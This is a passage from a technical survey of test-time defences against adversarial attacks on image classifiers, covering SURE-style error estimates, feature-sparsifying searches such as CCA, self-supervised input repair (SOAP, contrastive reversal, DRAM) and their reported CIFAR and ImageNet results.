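For a neural network, computing all K derivatives would take too long. Soltanayev and Chun instead add a small random disturbance to the input and measure how the output changes, which requires only one extra run of the denoiser. Tachella and Davies (2026), in *Self-Supervised Learning from Noisy and Incomplete Data*, note that one disturbance is usually enough for an image, because denoisers act locally and the errors average out over many pixels. They also note that SURE can estimate the error on a single image at test time, which is what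 a defender would want.

SURE requires Gaussian noise with a known variance and a (weakly) differentiable denoiser. If the assumed variance is too high and the denoiser's derivatives are close to zero, the estimate is too low by the excess variance. *UNSURE* (Tachella, Davies and Jacques, 2024) describes networks trained with SURE as brittle when the noise level is wrong. It proposes a variant that works without knowing the level but gives a less accurate denoiser, and whose basic form still assumes independent Gaussian noise. *Learning to Recorrupt* (2026) explains that if the noise is correlated between pixels, the derivative term becomes the trace of Σ · ∂h/∂y. The covariance matrix Σ describes how the noise in each pixel varies with the noise in every other.

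Batson and Royer (2019), in *Noise2Self*, replace knowledge of the noise distribution with a restriction on the denoiser. They divide the pixels into groups and require that the output for a group not depend on the input pixels in that group. A simple example is the "donut" median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of the pixels around it and leaves out the pixel itself. For such a denoiser f,

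E‖f(y) − y‖² = E‖f(y) − x‖² + E‖y − x‖²

The measured distance equals the true distance plus the total noise variance. This assumes that the noise averages to zero for any given clean image and that the noise in each group is independent of the noise elsewhere. The output for a pixel is then independent of that pixel's own noise, so the middle term of the expansion averages to zero.

The noise variance is the same for every denoiser, so the denoiser with the smallest measured distance is also the closest to the clean image. On a test image with Gaussian noise, Batson and Royer used this to find that the best radius for the donut filter was 3 pixels. With an ordinary median filter, which includes the central pixel, the measured distance increased with the radius and so could not be used to find the best one. Calculating the true distance would still require knowing the noise variance.

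Leaving out the pixel itself wastes information, since even a noisy pixel usually reveals a lot about its own clean value. Tachella and colleagues show that the lowest possible error under this restriction is the average variance of a clean pixel given all the other noisy pixels. If neighbouring pixels have little in common, the result can be arbitrarily bad. SURE allows a better denoiser but requires more knowledge of the noise.

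### Why an adversarial perturbation breaks these estimates

PGD's perturbation δ follows the gradient of the network's loss, so it does not average to zero over repeated attacks on the same image. Its values at different pixels also depend on each other because they all come from the same gradient.

The expansion above still holds when δ takes the place of the noise:

‖h(x̃) − x̃‖² = ‖h(x̃) − x‖² − 2⟨h(x̃) − x, δ⟩ + ‖δ‖²

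but the middle term no longer averages to zero. Suppose the surrogate keeps a fraction ρ of the perturbation and otherwise restores the clean image perfectly, so that h(x̃) = x + ρδ. Its true squared distance from the clean image is ρ²‖δ‖², while the measured distance from the observed input is (1 − ρ)²‖δ‖². The measured distance is smallest at ρ = 1, when the whole attack is still there. A defender who chose the surrogate with the smallest measured distance would therefore choose the worst one.

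Batson and Royer's restriction stops a denoiser from copying a pixel directly, but the denoiser can still reproduce a perturbation that it can infer from the surrounding pixels. For example, an attacker could shift all the pixels in each small block by the same amount and stay within the ε-ball. A donut filter would then carry the shift from a pixel's neighbours into its estimate of that pixel.

SURE can fail just as badly. Suppose every pixel has moved by exactly ε, and the defender treats the perturbation as Gaussian noise with variance ε². Suppose also that the denoiser removes most random noise, with an average derivative of 0.1, but happens to leave this particular perturbation untouched. The measured distance is zero, so SURE gives

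0 − ε² + 2ε² · 0.1 = −0.8ε²

The true squared error is ε² per pixel. SURE's derivative term reflects how the denoiser responds to random changes, but the attacker has chosen one direction in the 3,072-dimensional space of a CIFAR-10 image.

Random and adversarial directions affect networks very differently. For each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Liu and Wei mixed random directions with the direction of a PGD attack in varying proportions, keeping the size of the perturbation constant. As the mix went from purely random to purely adversarial, accuracy typically fell from 75% to 25% within about a ninth of the range.

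The problem remains when we average over many images instead of many attacks on one image. The perturbations might then average to zero, but the identities also require the perturbations to be unrelated to the denoiser's errors, and an adaptive attacker chooses perturbations to cause such errors.

The defender could restore SURE's assumptions by adding Gaussian noise of known variance to the observed input x̃. SURE would then be unbiased again, but with x̃ as the clean signal, so it would measure how well the denoiser recovers the attacked image.

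Even a correct estimate would measure distance in pixels, but the consistency signal depends on the error in the features. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, an attack at ε = 8/255 has a mean squared error of at most 0.001 per pixel, and it can still change the predicted class. A surrogate with an equally small pixel error could have features as misleading as those of the attacked image.

### Choosing a distance measure

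A mask needs a separate difference for each feature, but detectors and training procedures usually need a single number. The table applies three common measures to the six-feature example. A fourth measure compares the network's predictions, so its value would depend on the last layer's weights.

| Measure | Calculation | Attacked and clean | Attacked and surrogate | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
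| L1 distance | Sum of absolute differences | 3.5 | 2.8 | Whether the change is concentrated in a few features |
| L2 distance | Square root of the sum of squared differences | 1.86 | 1.52 | Small changes spread over many features |
| Cosine similarity | Product of the two lists, divided by their lengths | 0.88 | 0.92 | Changes in overall scale and in weak features |
| Divergence between predictions | Σ p · log(p/q) over the classes | – | – | Feature changes that leave the class probabilities alone |

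The L1 distance falls from 3.5 to 2.8. This loss of 0.7 equals the sum of the reference errors and is the largest the error bound allows. The loss is this large because every error in the example points in the attack's direction, as it would if part of the attack had survived purification.

L1 and L2 distances can rank inputs differently when the surrogate is imperfect. Suppose the surrogate for a harmless input is off by 0.01 on each of 512 features. The L1 distance is 5.12 and the L2 distance is 0.23. If an attack changes a single feature by 2.3 and the surrogate is perfect, both distances are 2.3. Only L2 ranks the attacked input as more suspicious than the harmless one. L2 is therefore the better choice when the surrogate has small errors everywhere, but it gives an attacker a reason to spread the change thinly across many features. Both distances also grow with the overall strength of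 the activations, so a fixed threshold may flag images just because their features are large.

Cosine similarity removes this dependence on scale, so it cannot detect an attack that halves every feature. Such an attack would lower the network's confidence and could change its answer because of the constants in the last layer. Strong features also dominate cosine similarity. In the example, the surrogate's largest error was on feature 4, which is zero in the clean image, and this error barely affected the similarity, which was 0.995.

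Comparing predictions takes the weights of the last layer into account, so a surrogate can differ from the clean image in irrelevant features without causing a false alarm. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the class probabilities that the network assigns to the two images. But ten class probabilities depend on only nine differences between scores, so at least 503 of the 512 independent directions in feature space have no effect on them. The divergence is also close to zero if the network confidently gives the same wrong answer for both images, even if their features differ. Near a boundary between classes, a small reference error can produce a large divergence on an unattacked image. The divergence is also not symmetric, so swapping the two images changes the result.

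Some measures compare whole images. Liu and Wei point out that the L2 distance between pixels can be large when an image has only moved sideways by one pixel. They also tested two measures that are less sensitive to such changes, using purifiers that add noise to an image and remove it in steps. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the feature statistics of two collections of images, so it cannot show whether a particular surrogate matches its own original. With one purifier, increasing the steps from 20 to 150 raised robust accuracy from 3.5% to 43.0%, while the FID from the clean images got worse, from 0.150 to 0.201.

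The other measure was the cosine distance between CLIP's features for the purified image and the clean one. With 10 steps, a second purifier brought attacked images closer to their originals by this measure, but robust accuracy was only 0.1%. With 100 steps, the images were further away than before purification, and robust accuracy was 23.7%. The three-part split may explain this. A light purifier shifts the features little but leaves most of the attack in place, and a single distance to the clean image cannot separate the purifier's shift from the remaining attack.

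## Searching near the input for a reference with sparser features

Ozfatura and colleagues search near the observed input for an image that activates the network's features less, and use it as the surrogate. They expect its features to be closer to those of the clean sample. The search, which they call a compressive counter-adversarial attack (CCA), needs no label or second network.

### How CCA works

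CCA has the same form as PGD but a different goal. It starts at the observed input, so x̂₀ = x̃, and then repeats the update

x̂ₜ₊₁ = proj( x̂ₜ − α · sign(∇‖z(x̂ₜ)‖₁) )

Here ‖z‖₁ is the L1 norm of the penultimate features, the sum of their absolute values. The minus sign makes each step lower this sum, and proj keeps the image in the ε-ball around x̃. Ozfatura and colleagues take ten steps of α = 2/255 with ε = 8/255, so four steps in one direction move a pixel value to the edge of the ball.

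The method rests on the claim that attacks mostly add false activations. Suppose k of an image's d features are inconsistent. If some image in the ball around the clean sample had only d − k nonzero features, the defender could classify that image without a mask. Ozfatura and colleagues accept that no such image may exist, but still expect a sparser neighbour to be a useful reference. They use the L1 norm in place of the number of active features because a count has no useful gradient.

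In the earlier six-feature example, the clean features add up to 6.7 and the attacked ones to 8.0, so the search should lower the sum. But the sum doesn't show which features should fall. The search could reach 6.7 by removing 1.3 of the 2.3 units of false activation in features 2 and 4, or by lowering feature 5 from 2.2 to 0.9, although its clean value is 3.0.

The features that fall furthest will tend to be those that small pixel changes affect most. These may well be the ones the attack raised, since the attack was also limited to small pixel changes. However, nothing in CCA favours restoring a feature that the attack lowered. If an attack lowers a feature from 2.0 to 1.2 and the search lowers it further to 1.1, the surrogate's signal is 0.1, while the oracle's is 0.8. The search also lowers features on unattacked inputs, where the correct signal is zero.

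### Masking with the surrogate or classifying it

Ozfatura and colleagues use the surrogate, x̂, in two ways. One is latent masking with CCA (LM-CCA), in which x̂ replaces the clean sample when the defence makes the mask. Training still uses masks made from the true clean sample, so the network doesn't receive the surrogate's less accurate masks until test time.

A fixed k may not suit every image or attack. Latent compression with CCA (LC-CCA) therefore drops the mask and classifies x̂ itself.

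The experiments used ResNet-18 and PGD-20. Without either method, the network had 47.33% robust and 84.68% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 23.87% robust and 58.97% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100.

| Dataset | Smoothing γ | LM-CCA robust | LM-CCA clean | LC-CCA robust | LC-CCA clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 55.64% | 79.47% | 55.80% | 80.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 63.40% | 82.15% | 56.86% | 79.12% |
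| CIFAR-10 | 0.15 | 62.21% | 81.75% | 55.53% | 79.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 55.10% | 79.49% | 54.63% | 82.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.05 | 28.48% | 55.56% | 27.00% | 56.27% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 28.59% | 57.99% | 28.36% | 57.64% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.15 | 27.70% | 57.97% | 28.86% | 57.51% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2 | 30.49% | 52.56% | 29.30% | 57.58% |

Ozfatura and colleagues recommend γ = 0.1 for LM-CCA and γ = 0.2 for LC-CCA. With these settings, LM-CCA raises robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 16.07 points, to 63.4%, and LC-CCA raises it by 7.3 points, to 54.63%. Each lowers clean accuracy by about 2.6 points. On CIFAR-100, the gains are smaller, at 4.72 points for LM-CCA and 5.43 for LC-CCA.

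LM-CCA's results on CIFAR-10 vary by more than 8 points depending on the smoothing, and its training curves are less stable than LC-CCA's. Ozfatura and colleagues suggest that shrinking the inconsistent features instead of deleting them might help, but they did not test this. The LM-CCA figures for CIFAR-10 at γ = 0.05 also appear elsewhere in the paper as LC-CCA results, so one of the two entries is probably a mistake.

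To see how well the surrogate replaces the clean sample, we can divide LM-CCA's gain by the gain from the oracle's mask at the same γ. The paper doesn't state k for LM-CCA. If it is 50, as in the main oracle experiment, the shares at γ = 0.1 are

CIFAR-10: (63.40 − 47.33) / (89.02 − 47.33) ≈ 39%

CIFAR-100: (28.59 − 23.87) / (46.38 − 23.87) ≈ 21%

With k = 75 or 100, the share would be between 39% and 41% on CIFAR-10, and 13% or 26% on CIFAR-100. The oracle's accuracy may partly reflect leaked label information, so the ordinary network's clean accuracy is another reasonable ceiling. With that ceiling, LM-CCA closes 43% of the gap on CIFAR-10 and 13% on CIFAR-100.

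Part of the CIFAR-100 gain comes from a weak baseline. Adversarially trained networks often lose robust accuracy late in training, and the figures above come from the last epoch. Ozfatura and colleagues also give results for the epoch with the best accuracy on 1,000 held-out training images. Choosing that epoch raises the ordinary network from 23.87% to 28.61%, about the same as LM-CCA's last-epoch result of 28.59%. LM-CCA also rises, to 30.96%, but its lead shrinks to 2.35 points. On CIFAR-10, LM-CCA still leads the ordinary network by 17.8 points, with 67.1% against 49.3%.

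Ozfatura and colleagues also report that both methods beat the 51.23% of CIFS on CIFAR-10, but the CIFS figure comes from an adaptive attack.

### The surrogate can lie 2ε from the clean sample

Ozfatura and colleagues think LC-CCA's main limit is that its reference can be up to 2ε from the clean sample. For example, if an attack changes a pixel value from 100 to 108, the search can choose any value from 100 to 116.

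The oracle test mentioned earlier moved each surrogate back into the ε-ball around the clean sample. On CIFAR-10 at γ = 0.1, this gave 79.3% robust accuracy and raised clean accuracy from 79.12% to 90.48%. With no smoothing, the oracle version reached 82% robust and 85.11% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, its robust accuracy was between 56.15% and 58.93%, about twice that of LC-CCA.

The oracle's correction removes part of the attack by itself, so these results don't show that a sparser image is a good reference. In the example, the oracle returns 116 to 108 but leaves 100 unchanged. PGD tends to push pixel values to the edge of the ball. If a search moved each of those values up or down by 8 at random, about half would land on their clean values, and the oracle would return the others to their attacked values. A random search would undo about half of the attack with the oracle's help. Ozfatura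 and colleagues did not test a random search, which would show how much of the 79.3% depends on lowering the features.

The rise in clean accuracy probably comes from training, where the network receives surrogates that stay closer to the clean images. It can't come from the oracle's correction at test time, which does nothing for an unattacked input because x̃ and x are the same image.

A variant called LC-CCA* confines the search to the ball around the clean sample during training, when the defender has that sample, and to the ball around the observed input at test time. LC-CCA*_δ widens the training ball by a margin δ so that the network also trains on surrogates slightly further from the clean sample, like those it will receive in deployment.

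| Method on CIFAR-10 | Robust, γ = 0.05 | Clean, γ = 0.05 | Robust, γ = 0.1 | Clean, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC-CCA | 55.80% | 80.21% | 56.86% | 79.12% |
| LC-CCA with oracle correction | 78.70% | 89.78% | 79.30% | 90.48% |
| LC-CCA* | 55.43% | 89.85% | 49.00% | 90.56% |
| LC-CCA*_δ, δ = 1/255 | 59.87% | 88.78% | 55.02% | 90.01% |
| LC-CCA*_δ, δ = 2/255 | 59.15% | 88.51% | 57.58% | 88.54% |

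LC-CCA* has almost the same clean accuracy as the oracle version, but its robust accuracy is 23 to 30 points lower. The better clean accuracy therefore comes from the change in training, while most of the gain in robust accuracy requires the clean sample at test time.

With δ = 1/255 and γ = 0.05, the margin recovers a few points, and the network reaches 59.87% robust and 88.78% clean accuracy, 12.54 and 4.10 points above standard adversarial training. LM-CCA's robust accuracy is higher, but this is the paper's best result that improves both figures without an oracle at test time. However, training on images closer to the clean ones may leave the network itself less robust, so the defence would rely more on the search.

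### How close the features come

The only direct evidence that CCA approaches the clean features comes from the four test images mentioned earlier. Their individual cosine similarities are as follows.

| Image | Prediction under attack | Attacked and clean | Surrogate and clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog | Bird | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Cat | Frog | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Deer | Airplane | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Cat | Bird | 0.91 | 0.94 |

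The similarity rises in every case, but Ozfatura and colleagues chose images whose predictions CCA had corrected, so the features were especially likely to have moved in the right direction. More than a third of attacked test images remain misclassified even with the better of the two methods, and they report no similarities for these images. They also found no clear visual improvement in the images, and describe CCA as regularising the features rather than purifying the image.

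Cosine similarity also cannot show whether CCA has shrunk the true features along with the false ones. For LM-CCA, a more useful measure would be the number of features that the surrogate's mask shares with the oracle's. Two random sets of 50 features out of 512 would share about five on average. The paper does not report this overlap, so the evidence that CCA finds the right features is indirect and comes from LM-CCA's accuracy.

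### Attacks that know about the search

Ozfatura and colleagues also tested both methods with PGD-40. On CIFAR-10 at γ = 0.1, doubling the steps lowered LM-CCA's accuracy from 63.4% to 62.87% and LC-CCA's from 56.86% to 56.72%. These small drops suggest that PGD had nearly converged on its objective, but they don't show that the objective covered the whole defence. The paper describes no attack that takes the search into account.

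An attacker who knew about CCA could compute gradients through its ten steps or approximate them with BPDA. A simpler option would be to change the goal of PGD to

maximise L(f(x̃), y) − λ‖z(x̃)‖₁

where λ sets the weight of the second term. This would favour attacked images that already have a low feature sum, leaving the search little to remove. The attacker could also concentrate on lowering the true class's features, which CCA doesn't restore. Until someone runs such attacks, 63.4% is an upper bound on LM-CCA's robust accuracy, and the true figure could be much lower.

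### Searches with other goals

Other defences run a similar search but guide it with the network's predictions. *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2021) introduced Hedge Defense, which raises the loss summed over all classes. It starts from a random point in the ε-ball around the observed input and takes 20 steps of 4/255. The summed loss is smallest when the network assigns every class the same probability, so raising it moves the image towards a more definite prediction.

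Hedge Defense relies on a side effect of adversarial training, which makes the loss flatter for the true class than for the others. The loss for false classes should therefore rise faster, and their probabilities should fall. On the strongest network that Wu and colleagues tested, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 66.16% to 72.66%. It rose only from 66.15% to 68.61% when an image counted as misclassified if any of nine attacks succeeded. The gain may not be real, since Croce and colleagues designed an attack for Hedge Defense and found a similar network slightly less robust with the defence than without it.

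The search in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* (Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues, 2021) raises only the network's confidence in the class it already predicts. It takes two signed gradient steps of 0.15 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. This can make it harder to start an attack from a correctly classified image. But if an attack has already succeeded, the search moves the image further into the wrong class, so the result is a poor stand-in for the clean sample.

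In a more recent paper, *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*, Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025) measure a network's certainty by the entropy of its class probabilities, −Σ p · log(p), which is low when one class dominates. They found that undefended networks often give attacked images wrong predictions with low entropy. Their method, REAL, therefore raises the entropy to move the image back towards a class boundary, then lowers it in the hope that the image settles in the correct class. Hedge Defense makes the opposite assumption, that attacks leave predictions uncertain. The assumptions may differ because Hedge Defense is meant for adversarially trained networks, which tend to be less confident.

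Searching with entropy alone works poorly. In one test with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under PGD from 0.15% to 23.54% but lowered clean accuracy from 86.42% to 44.70%. Ma and colleagues' full method, in which the same steps also reduce a self-supervised loss, has 62.43% accuracy under PGD and 78.82% without an attack. When they used BPDA to attack the whole process, accuracy was 18.7%, compared with 3.6% when the search used the self-supervised loss alone.

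### Attacking the input again until its label changes

In *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) propose a search that stops as soon as the prediction changes. They assume that a separate detector has already flagged the input as attacked, so the current label must be wrong. Many attacks stop just past the boundary of the correct class, so a second attack that lowers the network's confidence in the wrong label should push the image back across it.

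For the second attack, Morimoto and colleagues tried three standard methods. The first is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), to which they added a search for the smallest step that changes the label. The second is the basic iterative method (BIM), a close relative of PGD. The third is DeepFool, which repeatedly estimates the nearest class boundary and steps towards it.

They tested the method on MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each combination of dataset and original attack, they took 1,000 images that the network had classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. The method recovered more than 91% of the original labels for every combination, whichever of the three second attacks it used. In a test on ten spoken commands, it recovered at least 97.9%.

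The table gives the CIFAR-10 results with BIM as the second attack. Sizes are average L2 distances in pixels. The direction column gives the cosine similarity between the original attack and the reversed repair, so 1 would mean that the repair pointed in exactly the opposite direction to the attack.

| Original attack | Size of attack | Size of repair | Direction | Labels recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
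| FGSM | 1.139 | 0.0046 | 0.451 | 99.2% |
| BIM | 0.270 | 0.0008 | 0.833 | 100% |
| DeepFool | 0.196 | 0.0047 | 0.479 | 100% |
| Carlini–Wagner (seeks a minimal change) | 0.157 | 0.0005 | 0.568 | 100% |
| JSMA (changes selected pixels) | 0.724 | 0.0064 | 0.045 | 99.3% |
| LocalSearch (uses only class scores) | 5.756 | 0.0305 | 0.001 | 91.1% |
| HopSkipJump (uses only predicted labels) | 0.468 | 0.0001 | 0.208 | 100% |

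Even for DeepFool, where the repair is largest relative to the attack, it is only 2.4% of the attack's size. By the triangle inequality, the repaired images therefore remain, on average, at least 97.6% as far from the clean originals as the attacked images were. The method recovers labels well, but the repaired images are poor references for comparing features. An attacked image and its repair lie close to the same class boundary and are likely to have nearly identical features, so the consistency signal would almost vanish.

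The high success rates also depend on how far the original attack goes past the boundary. An attack that moved every CIFAR-10 pixel value by 8/255 would have an L2 size of 1.74, more than six times that of the BIM attack in the table. Wu and colleagues found that random noise alone restored an undefended network's accuracy from 0.04% to 84.37% under an attack that seeks the smallest change. Under PGD at 8/255, the same noise left accuracy at zero. The re-attack method may have similar trouble with attacks that keep increasing the loss after the label has changed, although its steps follow the gradient and are more effective than noise.

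Targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong class, expose another weakness. On CIFAR-10, when FGSM targeted the class the network had ranked second on the clean image, the method recovered about 96% of labels. The rate fell to 27% for the third-ranked class and 12% for the fifth. Iterative attacks were easier to reverse, with about 85% of labels recovered when BIM targeted the fifth-ranked class. Morimoto and colleagues attribute the failures to the layout of the classes, since the region of the wrong class may not border that of the correct class, or the gradient may point towards a third class. An adaptive attacker could look for such places, but they didn't test this.

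The method also depends on the detector. If the detector flags an unattacked image, the search turns a correct label into a wrong one. With a detector called A²D, accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images ranged from 85.6% to 96.4% across settings, exactly matching the share of images the detector did not flag. The setting with the fewest false alarms also missed the most attacks. With that setting, the method recovered the correct label for only about 74% of attacked images, compared with about 90% with the best setting for attacked images.

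## Repairing the input by minimising a self-supervised loss

CCA looks for an image with lower features, and Hedge Defense looks for one with a more definite prediction. Other defences guide the search with a self-supervised task, which needs no label, such as working out which way up an image is. Attacks usually disrupt these tasks also, so the defender changes the observed input until the network does well on the task again. The result can serve as the surrogate reference.

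### The shared recipe

In the basic version, a network has an encoder that produces the features z(x), a classifier g that turns them into class scores, and an auxiliary head h that uses the same features for the self-supervised task. The defender trains all three parts on images with known labels, keeping both the classification loss and the self-supervised loss L_aux low. At test time the weights stay fixed and the defender changes the image instead:

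minimise L_aux(x̃ + δ) over δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε_r

Here ε_r is the repair budget, the most that any pixel value may change. The search is PGD with the sign reversed,

δₜ = clip( δₜ₋₁ − γ · sign(∇L_aux(x̃ + δₜ₋₁)), −ε_r, ε_r )

where γ is the step size. The surrogate x̂ is x̃ plus the final δ.

Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021), in *Online Adversarial Purification Based on Self-Supervised Learning*, note that recovering the clean sample is an underdetermined problem, since different clean images can lead to the same attacked one. They instead seek an image that the network classifies correctly. Because they do not have the label, they minimise the self-supervised loss L_aux and assume that this also lowers the classification loss.

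A defence that compares features needs the stronger assumption that a low L_aux brings the features close to z(x). Minimising L_aux does not ensure this, because the auxiliary head responds to only some changes in the features. Many images besides the clean sample can therefore have an equally low loss.

Even the weaker assumption can fail. *Probabilistic and Semantic Descriptions of Image Manifolds and Their Applications* (2023) describes a defence in which the classifier and an image decoder use the same short code. The paper notes that class predictions and reconstructions are still hard to keep consistent, and assumes that they are more likely to agree where the code has a high probability. The defence therefore repairs the input by minimising a variational autoencoder's loss, which penalises improbable codes as well as poor reconstructions.

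### SOAP and its three tasks

Shi and colleagues call their method self-supervised online adversarial purification (SOAP). They tried three tasks, each with its own loss:

| Task | Self-supervised loss |
|---|---|
| Reconstruct the image from its features | ‖x − h(z(x + η))‖² |
| Recognise how far the image has been rotated | −Σ_ω log h(z(x_ω))_ω |
| Give two views of the image the same class scores | ‖g(z(a₁(x))) − g(z(a₂(x)))‖² |

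In the first loss, η is random noise that SOAP adds during training and omits at test time. In the second, x_ω is the image rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and h gives a probability for each angle. In the third, a₁ and a₂ produce two views of the image, for example by cropping and flipping it.

The reconstruction loss rises when an attack removes information that the decoder needs or adds something it cannot reproduce. Minimising this loss raised a small network's accuracy under PGD on MNIST digits from 0.58% to 61.88%. Shi and colleagues did not use it on CIFAR-10 because autoencoders reconstruct photographs poorly. When Ma and colleagues later tried it on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, accuracy under PGD was only 17.29%. The losses of clean and attacked images also overlapped too much to tell the two apart.

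Rotation prediction is sensitive to damage to the shapes that show which way is up. In ResNet-18, the head computes four rotation scores from 512 features, and the probabilities depend only on three differences between those scores. The upright image's features can therefore move in at least 509 of 512 independent directions without changing that image's term in the loss. An attack that made a cat look like an upright frog could leave the loss low.

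The consistency loss compares the class scores of two views of an image, so it is closer to the classification task. An attacker fits a perturbation to one exact arrangement of pixels, so cropping or flipping the image can weaken it. The two views then receive different scores and the loss rises. But if both views receive the same wrong scores, the loss is zero.

On CIFAR-10, SOAP takes five steps of 4/255. The attacker's ε is unknown, so SOAP runs the search with a range of repair budgets and keeps the smallest that reaches the lowest loss. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the average loss stopped falling at a budget slightly above the true ε. The following results are for ResNet-18.

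| Method on CIFAR-10 | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 90.54% | 15.42% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 74.23% | 47.43% | 42.11% |
| Rotation task, no repair | 73.64% | 5.77% | 0.47% |
| Rotation task, with repair | 71.97% | 35.80% | 38.53% |
| Consistency task, no repair | 86.36% | 22.81% | 0.15% |
| Consistency task, with repair | 84.07% | 51.02% | 51.42% |
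| Consistency task, best budget for each image | 94.06% | 59.45% | 62.29% |

Training on the extra task alone gives almost no protection against PGD, so the gain comes from the repair. The comparison with adversarial training is too favourable to SOAP, because Ozfatura and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 scored about 10 points higher on clean images and 5 points higher under PGD-20.

Shi and colleagues present the last row as an upper bound on what SOAP can achieve. That row uses the true label to pick a budget for each image, so an image counts as correct if any budget gives the right answer. This is why its clean accuracy exceeds the undefended network's, and why it cannot be used to judge how good the repaired images are as references.

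Repair can also considerably reduce accuracy on unattacked images. With a larger network on CIFAR-100, repair using the consistency task lowered clean accuracy from 74.04% to 61.01%. It therefore changed a correct prediction into a wrong one for at least 13% of clean images, so it must have moved their features substantially.

Shi and colleagues found that SOAP's search worked better with a few large steps than with many small ones, although large steps leave some noise in the image. They train the network on noisy images so that it can still classify the result, but any effect of the leftover noise on the features would add to the reference error.

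### Reverse attacks with a contrastive loss

Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, apply the same idea to networks that someone else has already trained. They leave the classifier unchanged and pass its penultimate features through a small two-layer network, which they train on clean images. Its outputs, written c here, should be similar for different views of one image and dissimilar for views of different images. For two views i and j of the same image, the loss is

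−log [ exp(cos(cᵢ, cⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(cᵢ, cₖ)/τ) ]

where cos is cosine similarity, the sum in the denominator includes views of other images, and τ = 0.2 controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between similar and dissimilar pairs.

At test time, the defence makes four randomly cropped and recoloured views of the observed input and takes views of other images for comparison. It takes 40 gradient steps, starting from the input plus random noise. The repair budget is 2ε, so the surrogate can lie up to 3ε from the clean sample, compared with 2ε for CCA.

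Attacks on the classifier also raise this loss, and the repair lowers it again. But the loss only requires an image's views to resemble each other more than they resemble other images. A cat image whose views all share the same frog-like features can meet that requirement, so the loss may not distinguish the right class from a wrong one.

Mao and colleagues give one of the few direct measurements of how far a repair restores the features. For images whose repaired version was assigned the same class as the clean one, they compared the distance to the clean features before and after repair. The repair shortened the average distance by only about 10%, even though the classes matched.

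A reference with that much error would be nearly useless for measuring how far the attack moved the features. By the triangle inequality, the average distance between the attacked and repaired features could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.9 times the distance an oracle would measure. The repair may have moved the features across the class boundary without returning them to where they started.

Mao and colleagues also prove that using the correct answer to the self-supervised task raises an upper bound on accuracy, if that answer contains class information that the attacked image lacks. This condition is hard to meet because the repair, like a mask made with a surrogate, can get class information only from the observed input.

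In the reported CIFAR-10 results, the repair raised accuracy for the best network from 62.30% to 64.64% under a 50-step PGD attack, from 60.90% to 63.83% under Carlini–Wagner, and from 60.22% to 67.79% under AutoAttack. On an 18-layer network without adversarial training, it raised accuracy from zero to 34.4%. Ma and colleagues measured only 16% to 19% accuracy under attack for the method on a network of the same type, and clean accuracy fell from 92.28% to 74.94%.

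### DRAM

Tsai, Chao and colleagues (2023), in *Test-time Detection and Repair of Adversarial Samples via Masked Autoencoder*, argue that contrastive and rotation tasks discard too much of the image to reveal attacks reliably. Their method, DRAM, uses a masked autoencoder, a network that fills in hidden patches of an image from the visible ones. They trained it on about a million clean ImageNet photographs, separately from the classifier. Its loss is

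‖(1 − b) ⊗ x − D(b ⊗ x)‖

where b has a 1 for each visible pixel and a 0 for each hidden one, and D(b ⊗ x) is the autoencoder's prediction of the hidden part.

For detection, DRAM compares the losses on clean images with the losses on suspect inputs using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For repair, DRAM starts from a random change within the budget and takes signed gradient steps that lower the loss.

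The table covers four of the eight attacks that Tsai and colleagues tried. They set the detector to raise false alarms on 20% of clean images. The repair columns give the accuracy of two ResNet-50 classifiers, one undefended and one adversarially trained.

| Attack | Attacks detected | Undefended | Undefended, repaired | Adv. trained | Adv. trained, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 91.3% | 0.0% | 21.34% | 20.38% | 23.21% |
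| PGD, 16/255 | 98.4% | 0.0% | 13.12% | 8.83% | 11.01% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 57.4% | 0.84% | 41.79% | 40.82% | 43.75% |
| AutoAttack | 82.0% | 0.10% | 22.4% | 16.08% | 24.84% |

Across all eight attacks, DRAM detected about 82% of adversarial examples, compared with 74% for rotation prediction and 52% for the contrastive loss. DRAM also repaired inputs to the undefended classifier much better than the other two methods. Under PGD at 8/255, that classifier's accuracy reached only 1.89% with contrastive repair and 1.47% with rotation repair. On the adversarially trained classifier, both of these repairs slightly lowered accuracy under the same attack.

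The masked-autoencoder loss rises when changes in the hidden patches do not fit the visible ones, including changes in fine detail that would not affect a contrastive loss. It rises less for smaller changes and for changes that can be predicted from the surrounding image. Because the autoencoder is separate from the classifier, the loss does not measure which pixel changes affect the classifier's features. DRAM could therefore remove most of the visible disturbance but leave the small part that changes those features.

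Of the eight attacks, Carlini–Wagner was the hardest to detect, but DRAM restored the correct label most often for it. As with the re-attack method, restoring the label is weak evidence that the repaired input matches the clean sample.

### Attacking the repair itself

All three groups tested attackers who knew about the self-supervised task. These attackers maximised

L_cls(x̃, y) − λ · L_aux(x̃)

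which favours images that fool the classifier while still doing well on the task. The repair would then have little left to correct. Here are Mao and colleagues' results for an adversarially trained 18-layer network on CIFAR-10.

| λ | Accuracy without repair | Accuracy with repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.40% | 54.59% |
| 2 | 57.81% | 58.67% |
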